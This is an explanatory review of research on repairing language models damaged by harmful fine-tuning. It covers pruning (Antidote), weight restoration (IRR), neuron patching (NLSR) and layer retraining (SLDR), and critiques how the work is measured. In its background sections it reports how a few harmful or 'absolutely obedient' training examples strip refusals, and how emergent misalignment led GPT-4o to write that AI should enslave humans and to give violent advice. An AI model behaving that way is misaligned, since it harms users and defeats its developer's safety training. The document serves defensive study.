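# Locating and removing harmful fine-tuning changes by pruning weights and ablating directions

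## What harmful fine-tuning changes, and how a change can be cut out

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model harmful, whether or not anyone intended it. Companies and researchers routinely fine-tune models to teach them a specialist vocabulary or a programming task, and this training can undo safety behaviour that the developer built in earlier. One family of repairs finds the parts of the fine-tuned model that cause the harmful behaviour, then deletes them, restores them to an earlier state or suppresses them while the model runs. Researchers have tried this mostly on open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Little is known about whether it works on the much larger models now in use.

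### Weights, activations and the difference between two models

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. To process text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, which mostly multiply vectors by weight matrices. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt.

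Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream that connects them, a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own result to it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the effect of a harmful change in a middle layer can still be removed in a later one. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a behaviour may correspond to a direction, a unit vector spread across thousands of coordinates, rather than to any single coordinate.

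Fine-tuning starts from existing weights θ and searches for a change Δθ that makes the desired answers in the new dataset more probable. The values in Δθ, the new weights minus the old ones, are called delta parameters. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but usually only slightly. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that delta parameters mostly stay within 0.002.

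*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a now very common alternative that takes fewer resources. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small addition, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, which has 25 million weights, a rank-32 addition trains 320,000 numbers and a rank-1 addition only 10,000. At rank 1, the addition always pushes the layer's output along one fixed vector, and only the strength of the push depends on the input.

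As Hu and colleagues point out, subtracting BA recovers the original weights exactly. Anyone who still has BA or the old checkpoint can therefore undo the harm completely, but this also removes everything else the model gained from fine-tuning, including the task it was fine-tuned for. A targeted repair is worth the trouble only if the harmful part of the change can be separated from the useful part.

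### Two different faults

The older of the two faults is the loss of refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two chat models that normally refused harmful requests and trained each on ten such requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions. The share of answers that a GPT-4 judge placed in the worst category rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The GPT-3.5 training run cost less than 20 cents.

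Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even when the data is not explicitly harmful. Ten examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, with no toxic content, raised its harmfulness rate to 87.3%. One pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the same model's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Users also can't detect the harm from the task score. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports that Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers more often as the share of harmful training data grew, while its accuracy on the user's own task hardly changed.

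Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice to people with everyday problems. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

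Either fault can occur without the other. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A standard jailbreak test can therefore miss emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong signal from such a test on its misaligned models. Evidence that a repair fixes one fault does not show that it fixes the other, so the repair has to be tested on both.

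To study the second fault, researchers deliberately fine-tune models to show it and call them model organisms. The standard training sets contain insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. The three advice sets produce misalignment rates of up to 40%. Researchers moved from code to text partly because code-trained models often give incoherent answers to general questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other fields, and found that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. Rao and colleagues used a typical smaller organism, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with either a single rank-1 LoRA addition or rank-32 additions throughout the model.

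These organisms are convenient to study but may be unrepresentative, because their training data are uniformly bad and a rank-1 addition confines the change to a single direction. Harm that arises by accident, from a mixed dataset and full fine-tuning, may well be more spread out. Misalignment also appears less consistently than the early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs.

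### What the scores measure

The usual measure of lost refusals is the harmful score, the share of answers to harmful prompts that an automatic judge marks as harmful. It is paired with task accuracy, the model's score on whatever the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Emergent misalignment is measured by the misalignment rate, the share of answers that a judge model scores as misaligned yet coherent. The common thresholds come from the supplement to the Betley paper. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence, which means only that the answer makes sense in context. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

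Papers use the same names for these measures but compute them differently. Huang and colleagues list three ways to compute the harmful score alone: a moderation model that flags answers, a GPT-4 judge with a five-point scale, and a search for particular strings. Papers that use the same kind of judge may still use different prompts. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a pruning method, samples 1,000 harmful instructions, while *Antibody* (2026), a defence applied before and during fine-tuning, uses 699.

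| Study | Test prompts | Judge | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330 harmful instructions | GPT-4, scale of 1 to 5 | Share of answers graded 5 |
| Huang and colleagues, *Antidote* | 1,000 harmful instructions | Moderation model | Share of answers flagged |
| *Antibody* | 699 harmful prompts | Moderation model | Share of answers flagged |
| Betley and colleagues | 8 open questions | GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 100 | Share of coherent answers below 30 |
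| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts | Stricter GPT-4o grader | Misaligned answers, after resampling incoherent ones |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 240 unfinished sentences | Claude Haiku 4.5, scale of 0 to 10 | Gap between models trained on insecure and on secure code |

The choice of questions alone can change a rate threefold. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the 20% for GPT-4o came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, while the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that questions from the original study nearly always drew worse answers than their other question sets. Schreiber and Goldstein also had two judge models score the same 100 completions, and the judges agreed only moderately.

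The denominator of the misalignment rate matters most when someone evaluates a repair. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are coherent and 16 of those are misaligned. The rate is 16% of all answers, or 20% of the coherent ones. If a cut damages the model so badly that only 20 of 100 answers are coherent, and 4 of those are misaligned, the rate over all answers falls to 4%, but the rate over coherent answers is still 20%. The cut has made the model less coherent without reducing the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. A misalignment rate is therefore hard to interpret without a coherence figure beside it.

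Surface features of the data, such as answer length, can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues at first saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist further training on bad answers. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, training on bad answers could misalign the model again.

For all these reasons, rates from different studies cannot be compared directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in research on fine-tuning security in general, where definitions and test criteria differ from paper to paper. It is safer to compare the same model before and after a repair within one study, using the same questions and judge.

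### Locating, cutting and checking

Every repair of this kind has three steps, and the first is to locate the parts of the model that carry the harm. One way is to run examples of harmful questions and answers through the model and give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the output on those examples. Another is to compare the model with its earlier checkpoint, either weight by weight or by recording how the activations on the same prompts have shifted. Wang and colleagues compared activations in this way when they searched GPT-4o for persona latents, internal features that are active when text is in the voice of a certain kind of character.

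A change can be cut out by intervening on the model's weights or activations. Pruning sets selected weights to zero, while restoration returns selected weights or components to their values before fine-tuning. Direction ablation leaves the weights unchanged and removes the component of each activation vector h along a unit vector d, replacing h with h − (h·d)d. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of d, which need not reduce that component to zero.

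Checking the repair means measuring the harm again, along with coherence, task accuracy and other wanted behaviour. The test prompts must be new. Huang and colleagues insist on using different harmful examples to corrupt the model, repair it and test it, because a successful repair proves very little if the defender already knew the attack data.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which the company hosting the model has but a customer using it only through an interface does not. Most also need examples of the harmful behaviour, at least to find the target. Methods that restore the original weights, or that compare the model before and after fine-tuning, also need the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. *Antidote* doesn't need that checkpoint and instead uses the fine-tuned weights and a set of harmful question-and-answer pairs.

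### Why a random cut belongs in the experiment

A drop in harmful answers after a cut does not prove that the cut removed the harmful part, because random cuts also affect models, sometimes in surprising ways. Yu and colleagues deleted 90%, and in some cases 99%, of the delta parameters at random and scaled up the rest to compensate. The fine-tuned models kept nearly all their skill at mathematics, coding and following instructions. But deleting just 10% of the complete weights, original values included, brought scores close to zero.

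Their algebra shows why a control is necessary. Let Δh be what fine-tuning adds to a layer's output. If someone deletes a random fraction p of the delta parameters and multiplies the rest by γ, the average addition becomes (1 − p)γΔh. Setting γ to 1/(1 − p) preserves the average addition, and the result above relies on this rescaling. Without it, γ is 1, so deleting a random half of the delta parameters halves the addition on average, including both its harmful and useful parts. We should therefore expect some drop in harmful answers even if the deletion method hasn't located the harmful changes.

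Many delta parameters are redundant, so a good score on the user's task doesn't prove that the cut was precise either. *DARE the Extreme* (2024), a follow-up on the same technique, reports that removing delta parameters at random generally preserves performance better than selecting them by importance.

The remedy is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen weights or directions of equal size. For pruning, that means deleting the same number of weights from the same layers. If the random cut lowers the harmful score as much as the chosen one, the search for which weights to cut contributed nothing. Directions need more careful matching because a random direction in a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions captures on average one five-thousandth of a vector's squared length, so ablating it barely disturbs the model. Beating that control is easy, so a stricter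 test removes a random component as large as the one the chosen direction removes.

To judge each method, we therefore need to know how precisely the harm is localized and what removing it damages. If the harm is localized, cutting the chosen part should reduce it more than an equally large cut elsewhere. Damage has to be measured both on the task the model was fine-tuned for and on everything else it could do before.

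## Setting to zero the weights that matter most for harmful answers

Antidote changes the weights once, by a fixed rule, with no further training, which makes it one of the simplest repairs to examine for precision and damage. Huang and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They designed it for companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then host the result. These companies are responsible for what the model writes, even though the customer chooses the training examples.

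### From harmful examples to a pruned model

The company first trains the model for safety on harmful questions paired with safe answers, then fine-tunes it on the customer's data, some of which may be harmful. To apply Antidote, the company then runs a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, 2,000 pairs by default, through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight an importance score. It sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in a single step and deploys the result. Huang and colleagues found that Antidote took less than three minutes on an H100 GPU, compared with 1.7 hours for the two training stages.

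The importance score is the Wanda score, which comes from research on compressing models. For weight j and a dataset D, it is

score(j) = average over all examples X in D of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here wⱼ is the weight, Xⱼ is the input it multiplies on example X, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of that input, the square root of the sum of its squares over the tokens. A layer's output is a sum of weights times inputs, so deleting weight j removes wⱼ times its input from the sum at every token. The product |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of what is removed over all tokens. A small weight with a large input can therefore score higher than a large weight whose input is close to zero.

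Engineers who compress models delete the weights with the lowest importance scores, because removing them changes the output least. Antidote instead deletes the weights with the highest scores on harmful examples, on the theory that they cause the harmful answers.

The mask ratio is the share of weights to delete. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.2 by default and to 0.05 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ratio applies to all the weights scored in the fine-tuned model, not to the delta parameters or a smaller group already known to be harmful. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.2 would delete about 1.4 billion weights from a model with 7 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the "few harmful parameters" they mention in their lay summary.

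Antidote's result is also hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that deleting a random 10% of a model's complete weights brought its scores close to zero. Antidote deletes up to twice that share, and picks the most influential weights, yet the model still writes fluent answers. One possible explanation is that Antidote pruned only the low-rank LoRA matrices added by fine-tuning. That would mostly remove what fine-tuning had taught the model, whereas pruning the complete weights would also remove what it knew before. The formula doesn't show which weights were pruned.

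### A worked example

Suppose that one output of a layer depends on three weights, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, and that their inputs on the harmful examples have norms of 1, 5 and 2. The scores are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The second weight scores highest, although the first is more than twice its size. With a mask ratio of one third, Antidote sets the second weight to zero. For a token whose inputs are exactly 1, 5 and 2, this changes the output from 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.5 to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.

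Suppose the input norms on some harmless questions are 1, 6 and 2. The scores are then 0.8, 1.8 and 0.2, so the second weight again scores highest. Deleting it changes the output from −0.8 to 1.0, a larger change than on the harmful examples. If the norms were instead 1, 0.5 and 2, the second weight would score only 0.15, and deleting it would do little damage.

The weight scores 1.5 on the harmful examples in both cases, so that score alone can't show whether the cut is precise. There is reason to expect a lot of overlap, because harmful answers need grammar, vocabulary and subject knowledge just as harmless ones do, and the weights that supply these will score highly on both kinds of text.

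The score also ignores the sign of a weight. In the example, the second weight pushes the output down. If a higher output makes a harmful answer more likely, deleting this weight does too. Some later methods use signed scores and protect the weights that matter for benign data. Others restore the selected weights to earlier values instead of zeroing them.

### Results on Llama2-7B

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, for safety on 5,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on another 5,000 examples, passing through the data 20 times. They varied the share of harmful questions with harmful answers in this second set from none to half. The rest came from SST2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both training stages used LoRA at rank 256. The table gives the results in per cent, with and without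 Antidote.

| Harmful share of training data | Harmful score, no repair | Harmful score, Antidote | Task accuracy, no repair | Task accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 52.9 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 61.2 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 79.0 | 61.2 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 80.2 | 64.5 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| Average | 73.5 | 60.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

On average, the harmful score fell by 12.6 points and accuracy fell by 2 points. These figures are averages of the rows in the table from the paper's 2024 version, though the text of that version gives 11.56 and 1.45.

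The average also includes the row without harmful data, where Antidote had no harmful fine-tuning to undo. In the other four rows, the average harmful score fell from 78.8 to 62.9. With clean data, the harmful score rose slightly and accuracy still dropped by 2.3 points. A company that pruned every customer's model as a precaution would therefore make the harmless models slightly less accurate without making them safer.

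In the clean row, the moderation model flagged more than half of the answers even though the training data contained nothing harmful. In a separate test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate so low that fine-tuning hardly changed the model, and the harmful score was again close to 53. So the safety training had probably brought the score down only to about that level. Harmful fine-tuning raised it by about 26 points, and Antidote reversed about 60% of that rise.

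Llama2-7B is a weak starting point for testing safety repairs because it is a plain pre-trained model to which the experimenters added a modest amount of safety training, not a chat model that its developer had aligned at length. In a comparison of attacks and defences, Li and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness depends jointly on the model's architecture and its initial alignment. Antidote may therefore do better or worse on a model that starts with a harmful score near zero.

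Its results also hold on two other models of the same size. With a fifth of the training data harmful, the harmful score fell from 80.3 to 64.8 on Mistral-7B and from 80.9 to 59.4 on Gemma-7B, while accuracy on SST2 fell by 1 and 2.2 points. The reduction on Gemma-7B was the largest of the three models. These scores are all still high, and a model that gives flagged answers to 59% of harmful requests isn't safe to deploy.

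Antidote's results depend more on the task than on the model. SST2 only requires the model to pick one of two labels, which it can still do after considerable damage. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, Antidote cut the harmful score from 79.6 to 69.5 and accuracy from 92.7 to 88.0. On GSM8K, even with a lower mask ratio of 0.05, the harmful score fell from 77.8 to 65.3 and accuracy from 21.9 to 16.1, so the pruned model solved about a quarter fewer problems. The task score fell less on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, going from 43.3 to 41.8 while the harmful score fell by 13 points.

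Huang and colleagues also varied the mask ratio on SST2. Deleting the top 1% of weights lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 73.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. At 5% the score was 68.7, and at 15% it was 58.9, with accuracy down to 91.1. Going from 15% to 25% lowered the harmful score by only another 1.9 points but reduced accuracy by 11 points. Weights further down the ranking increasingly serve the task as well.

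It is unclear what share of the weights was set to zero in the main experiment. The set-up lists a default mask ratio of 0.2, but the main results for when a fifth of the data was harmful, a harmful score of 64.6 and an accuracy of 93.35, are identical to the results this test lists for a mask ratio of 0.1. The main results may therefore come from removing a tenth of the weights instead of a fifth.

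### Learning rate and number of epochs

Huang and colleagues tested four other defences, which act before or during fine-tuning, and found that a high learning rate or a large number of epochs weakened them. This is the argument for repairing a model after fine-tuning instead. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs sets how many times the model goes through the data. The company chooses both for each job. Vaccine and RepNoise are applied during the initial safety training and are meant to make the model resistant to later harmful data. Lisa and LDIFS are applied during fine-tuning and are meant to keep the model close to its safe state. More or larger training steps can overcome the resistance or move the model further from that state.

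Antidote works on the finished weights, and its formula includes neither fine-tuning setting, so Huang and colleagues call it "agnostic to the training hyper-parameters in the fine-tuning stage". This is true of the procedure, but only experiments can show whether the outcome is also independent of those settings. They tested this on GSM8K with a fifth of the data harmful.

| Learning rate | Harmful score, no repair | Harmful score, Antidote | Task accuracy, no repair | Task accuracy, Antidote |
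|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 |

The harmful score after pruning with Antidote rises by 15 points from the lowest learning rate to the highest. Most of that rise comes below a rate of 0.00001, the lowest at which the unrepaired model came close to its best accuracy. Antidote is steadier than Lisa and LDIFS over the three highest rates. Its score changes by only about 3 points, while the score rises from 64.4 to 77.3 with Lisa and from 59.0 to 78.5 with LDIFS.

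The number of epochs made even less difference to the harmful score. After 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs, the pruned models scored 61.5, 66.8, 66.6, 65.3 and 63.6, with no upward trend, compared with 76.5 to 79.9 for the unrepaired models. Accuracy varied more, with pruning reducing it from 26.5 to 19.8 in the 10-epoch model and from 24.6 to 13.9 in the 40-epoch model. Averaged over the five runs, the pruned models lost about a third of their accuracy.

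The text of the 2024 version of Antidote understates the loss of accuracy. It reports an average loss of 0.38 points in the learning-rate test, but the rows of the table give 3.46 points, a fifth of the accuracy the unrepaired models achieved. Antidote makes the choice of learning rate matter less, but users still have to choose the mask ratio, the share of weights set to zero, for each task. The experimenters lowered it for GSM8K. In 2026, Li and colleagues still listed defences that work across configurations as an open problem.

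Antidote also doesn't always beat its rivals. In the SST2 experiment, Lisa reached an average harmful score of 63.8 with the same accuracy as Antidote, and the two methods were level when 5% of the data was harmful. Antidote did better as the harmful share grew, scoring 64.5 against Lisa's 72.1 when half the data was harmful. Antidote can also be combined with Vaccine, which had no effect by itself on the average harmful score. Applying Vaccine before fine-tuning and Antidote afterwards lowered the score by 2.5 points more than Antidote alone, with no loss of accuracy.

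### Would random damage work as well?

Antidote's results show that deleting the selected weights reduces harm, but not that the selection matters. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that it may not. It added purely random perturbations to fine-tuned models that had become harmful. This also made the models less harmful, without any harmful examples or scores to guide it, although they became worse at the customer's task. Tiansheng Huang is the first author of the Antidote paper and also an author of *Panacea*.

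Wang and colleagues then replaced the random perturbation with an optimised one, which they also apply after fine-tuning. They did this because it was easy to reduce harm but hard to do so without making the model worse at its task. The optimised perturbation lowered the average harmful score by up to 21.2% while preserving task performance. They also found that layers differ in how much they matter for safety, and that this pattern varies between models.

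Random changes could lower a harmful score in at least two ways. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so noise of a similar size may disrupt what the model learned from it while leaving the much larger original weights mostly intact. Alternatively, the noise may garble the answers, and a moderation model doesn't flag garbled text as harmful. The harmful score, unlike the usual misalignment rate, has no coherence threshold to filter out such answers.

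Pruning with a random mask of the same size, as a control, would test whether Antidote does more than that. The main text of the 2024 version doesn't include this comparison. It includes two similar experiments, but neither gives much support to the idea that Antidote finds specifically harmful weights.

In one of them, Huang and colleagues computed the Wanda scores on benign data, from which they had removed every harmful example, so the top-scoring weights were the ones that mattered most for the customer's task. Deleting those weights left an average harmful score of 68.5, compared with 67.4 when the Wanda scores came from harmful data. Unrepaired models had averaged 78.8 over the same harmful shares in the main experiment, which suggests that about nine tenths of the reduction remained when the method had no information about harm. This estimate is rough, because Antidote's own scores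 were higher here than in the main experiment and some setting must have differed. The 1.1-point gap between harmful and benign data doesn't depend on that comparison.

Such a gap is barely measurable, because with 1,000 test prompts a harmful score near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The harmful data came out ahead by 0.4 to 2 points at all four harmful shares, so it may have a small real advantage. The result seems to me to suggest that the harmful dataset hardly matters, although Huang and colleagues read it as evidence that the dataset is necessary.

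 The two rankings probably overlap heavily, since the size of each weight enters both scores and only the input norms differ.

The other experiment varied the number of harmful examples. With none, each weight's score is just its size, so Antidote deletes the largest weights, which gave a harmful score of 72.1. The harmful score was 70.6 with five examples and 69.3 with 1,000, and adding more did not lower it further. If the unrepaired model scored 79.4, as in the main experiment, deleting the largest weights accounts for about 7 of the 10 points by which the harmful score fell.

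Two other results suggest that Antidote's pruning moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, rather than merely garbling its answers. Pruning did not lower the harmful score of the model trained on clean data, even though more than half of that model's answers were flagged. If pruning merely garbled answers, this score should have fallen too. Huang and colleagues also found that pruning significantly reduced how far the model's internal vectors had drifted from those of the safe model on the same safety examples. Indiscriminate damage should have increased this drift.

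The results don't show that pruning specifically removes the harmful part of what fine-tuning added. If pruning mainly affected the changes from fine-tuning and weakened all of them, useful and harmful alike, the model would move back towards its safe state, a model trained on clean data would stay about as safe as it was, and accuracy on the customer's task would drop. The tables show this pattern, including larger accuracy losses on GSM8K, where the model had more to learn from fine-tuning than a choice between two labels.

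Even a random mask of equal size would be too weak a control. The Wanda score picks out the weights whose deletion changes a layer's output most, so deleting the same number of random weights will usually disturb the model less. Antidote could therefore produce a lower harmful score just by doing more damage. A fairer experiment would adjust the number of randomly deleted weights until their removal reduced task accuracy as much as Antidote does, check that the answers were still coherent, and then compare the harmful scores.

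## Restoring selected parts to their state before fine-tuning

Antidote sets the weights it selects to zero, although weights are rarely zero before fine-tuning. Anyone who still has the earlier checkpoint can instead restore the selected weights to their old values. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, restoring it to 0.50 removes only the delta of 0.08. Pruning it to zero changes it by about seven times as much and also removes what it contributed to the original model.

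Researchers have tried repairing individual weights, neurons, layers and attention heads. Some methods restore the selected part to its state before fine-tuning, while others use the earlier model only as a guide and replace the part with something new.

### Undoing the changes that oppose safety

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, restore single weights. Their method is called IRR, for Identify, Remove and Recalibrate. It needs a deliberately harmful copy of the original model, which they make by fine-tuning the original on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives the safety vector s, which holds, for each weight, the change that leads from the harmful model to the safe one. A delta parameter δᵢ becomes a candidate for removal if

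δᵢ · sᵢ ≤ 0

This means fine-tuning moved the weight in the opposite direction to the safety vector. In the example above, the delta is +0.08, so the weight is a candidate if the safety vector is −0.02 at this weight. If the safety vector is +0.02, IRR keeps the value of 0.58, however much the weight matters for safety.

IRR then ranks the candidates by an importance score, which it computes on the original model from harmful questions paired with safe refusals:

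score(i) = average over questions of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂θᵢ)²

A high score means a small change in the weight would greatly change how likely the model is to refuse. IRR restores the highest-scoring candidates and leaves the others as they are. The user chooses what share of the candidates to restore.

Some of the restored weights will also have helped with the user's task, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. When it restores weight i, it adds the following to the others:

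−δᵢ · (column i of H⁻¹) / (entry i,i of H⁻¹)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how changes to different weights combine to affect the layer's error on task examples. For instance, if a neighbouring weight nearly always receives the same input as the weight that went from 0.58 back to 0.50, raising the neighbour by 0.08 almost cancels the effect of that change on the layer's output. The repaired model therefore also contains some weights with values from neither the original nor the fine-tuned model.

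In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on harmless data. They measured safety as the percentage of answers that a moderation model judged harmless. They compared IRR with Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning changes onto a subspace derived from the safety vector, and with RESTA, which adds the safety vector to all the weights.

| Repair | Maths model: plain harmful requests | Maths model: jailbreaks | Maths accuracy | Code model: plain harmful requests | Code model: jailbreaks | Code accuracy |
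|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 70.0 | 27.4 | 19.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9 | 82.9 | 22.6 | 99.9 | 79.4 | 11.9 |
| RESTA | 99.3 | 77.0 | 41.9 | 98.8 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| IRR | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 | 99.0 | 81.1 | 19.0 |

IRR brought both safety scores close to the original model's, which were almost 100 and 83, and barely reduced performance on either task. On a third task, in Chinese, RESTA scored higher against jailbreaks (88.9 versus IRR's 85.3) but lost nearly 4 points of accuracy, while IRR lost none.

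Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the control that Antidote's main experiments lacked, restoring randomly chosen delta parameters. This made the model safer too, but it typically reduced task performance much more than IRR did for the same gain in safety. Ranking parameters by importance without the sign test also reduced performance much more, whereas leaving out the recalibration made only a small difference. When they instead deleted random delta parameters and scaled up the rest to compensate, the safety score rose only from 80.1 to 80.2.

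The selected part wasn't always small. IRR restored 60% of the candidates for the maths model, 10% for the code model and 80% for the Chinese model. If the signs of the delta and the safety vector disagree about half the time, as they would by chance, these shares amount to roughly 30%, 5% and 40% of all the changes. The IRR paper also tested shares of only 1% to 5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA, and again reported better safety with little loss on the task.

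Only one of their tests included harmful data, 1,000 question-and-answer pairs mixed into the maths data. IRR again kept more task performance than RESTA as safety improved. For this test they added a variant that undoes every candidate change and then others, which may mean that the sign test alone did not find enough of the harm. The harmful pairs came from BeaverTails, the dataset also used for the safety vector, so the defender's examples closely resembled the attacker's.

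### Patching neurons from a safer reference model

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, take their replacement values from a model built to be safer than the original. They first train the base model with LoRA on questions with harmless answers, which gives the weights W₀. Further training on pairs of safer and less safe answers gives the aligned weights Wₐ. The reference model then continues in the same direction:

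Wₑ = (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀

NLSR uses β = 0.9. If a weight was 0.60 after the first stage and 0.50 after the second, its reference value is 1.9 × 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.41. Suppose harmful fine-tuning then raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.58. Restoring the weight would return it to 0.50, but NLSR patches it to 0.41.

To find the safety-critical neurons, NLSR runs a set of safety examples through the reference model and approximates each weight matrix with a lower-rank matrix that nearly preserves the layer's output. It then selects the 20% of entries with the largest absolute values. In the formulas, these "neurons" are positions in the LoRA matrices, so what NLSR repairs is closer to a single weight than to a neuron in the usual sense.

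NLSR next checks how badly fine-tuning damaged each layer. It takes the weights at the selected positions in the reference model, Rₑ, and in the fine-tuned model, Rₜ, and computes their cosine similarity:

S = ⟨Rₑ, Rₜ⟩ / (‖Rₑ‖ ‖Rₜ‖)

Low similarity indicates a damaged layer. NLSR ranks the layers by similarity and randomly chooses which to skip. It doesn't use a fixed cut-off because the number of layers below any given threshold varied greatly with the alignment method. The probability of skipping a layer starts at 0.5 and rises with its similarity, so on average at most half the layers are patched, and two runs can patch different layers.

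Yi and colleagues tested NLSR on Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. On the film-review task SST2, NLSR lowered the average harmful score from 61.1 to 22.8, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. The score was 53.1 with Safe LoRA and 49.8 with Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning and reduced accuracy to 65%. With 5% harmful data, NLSR lowered the score from 53.1 to 18.4 on Mistral-7B but only from 56.3 to 36.4 on Qwen2-7B.

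Patching the positions NLSR chose lowered the harmful score from 56.6 to 20.4, compared with 46.1 for an equal number of random positions and 31.4 for positions selected by the Wanda score, which Antidote uses. As with Antidote, random selection is a weak control, because the positions NLSR chose hold large weights.

Much of the benefit comes from making the reference safer than the original. Without any repair, the harmful score was 55.7 on the news-sorting task AG News and 53.2 on the school mathematics set GSM8K. Yi and colleagues' repair lowered these scores to 29.9 and 25.1. When they skipped the extrapolation step, presumably using the original aligned weights as patches, the scores fell only to 44.4 and 41.5. So restoring the original weights accounts for less than half of the improvement. Their main results give lower scores for the same two tasks, 19.7 and 15.4, apparently at the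 same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Locating the damage in a different fine-tuned model also made little difference. When they located the damaged neurons in the SST2 model and patched the same places in the AG News model, the harmful score was 19.2, compared with 19.7 when they located the neurons in the AG News model itself. Either different tasks damage the same places, or patching works even without precisely locating the damage in the model being patched.

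### Retraining two layers and switching them on when needed

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, use the original model to choose which layers to repair. They scale the weights of one layer up or down by 10% or 20% and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill time". For a scaling of α, the layer's score is

(refusals at 1 + α − refusals at 1 − α) / α

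and they keep the larger of the two values. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12 scored −185. At α = 0.1, a score of +200 means 20 more refusals with the strengthened layer than with the weakened one. Even neighbouring layers can therefore affect refusals in opposite ways.

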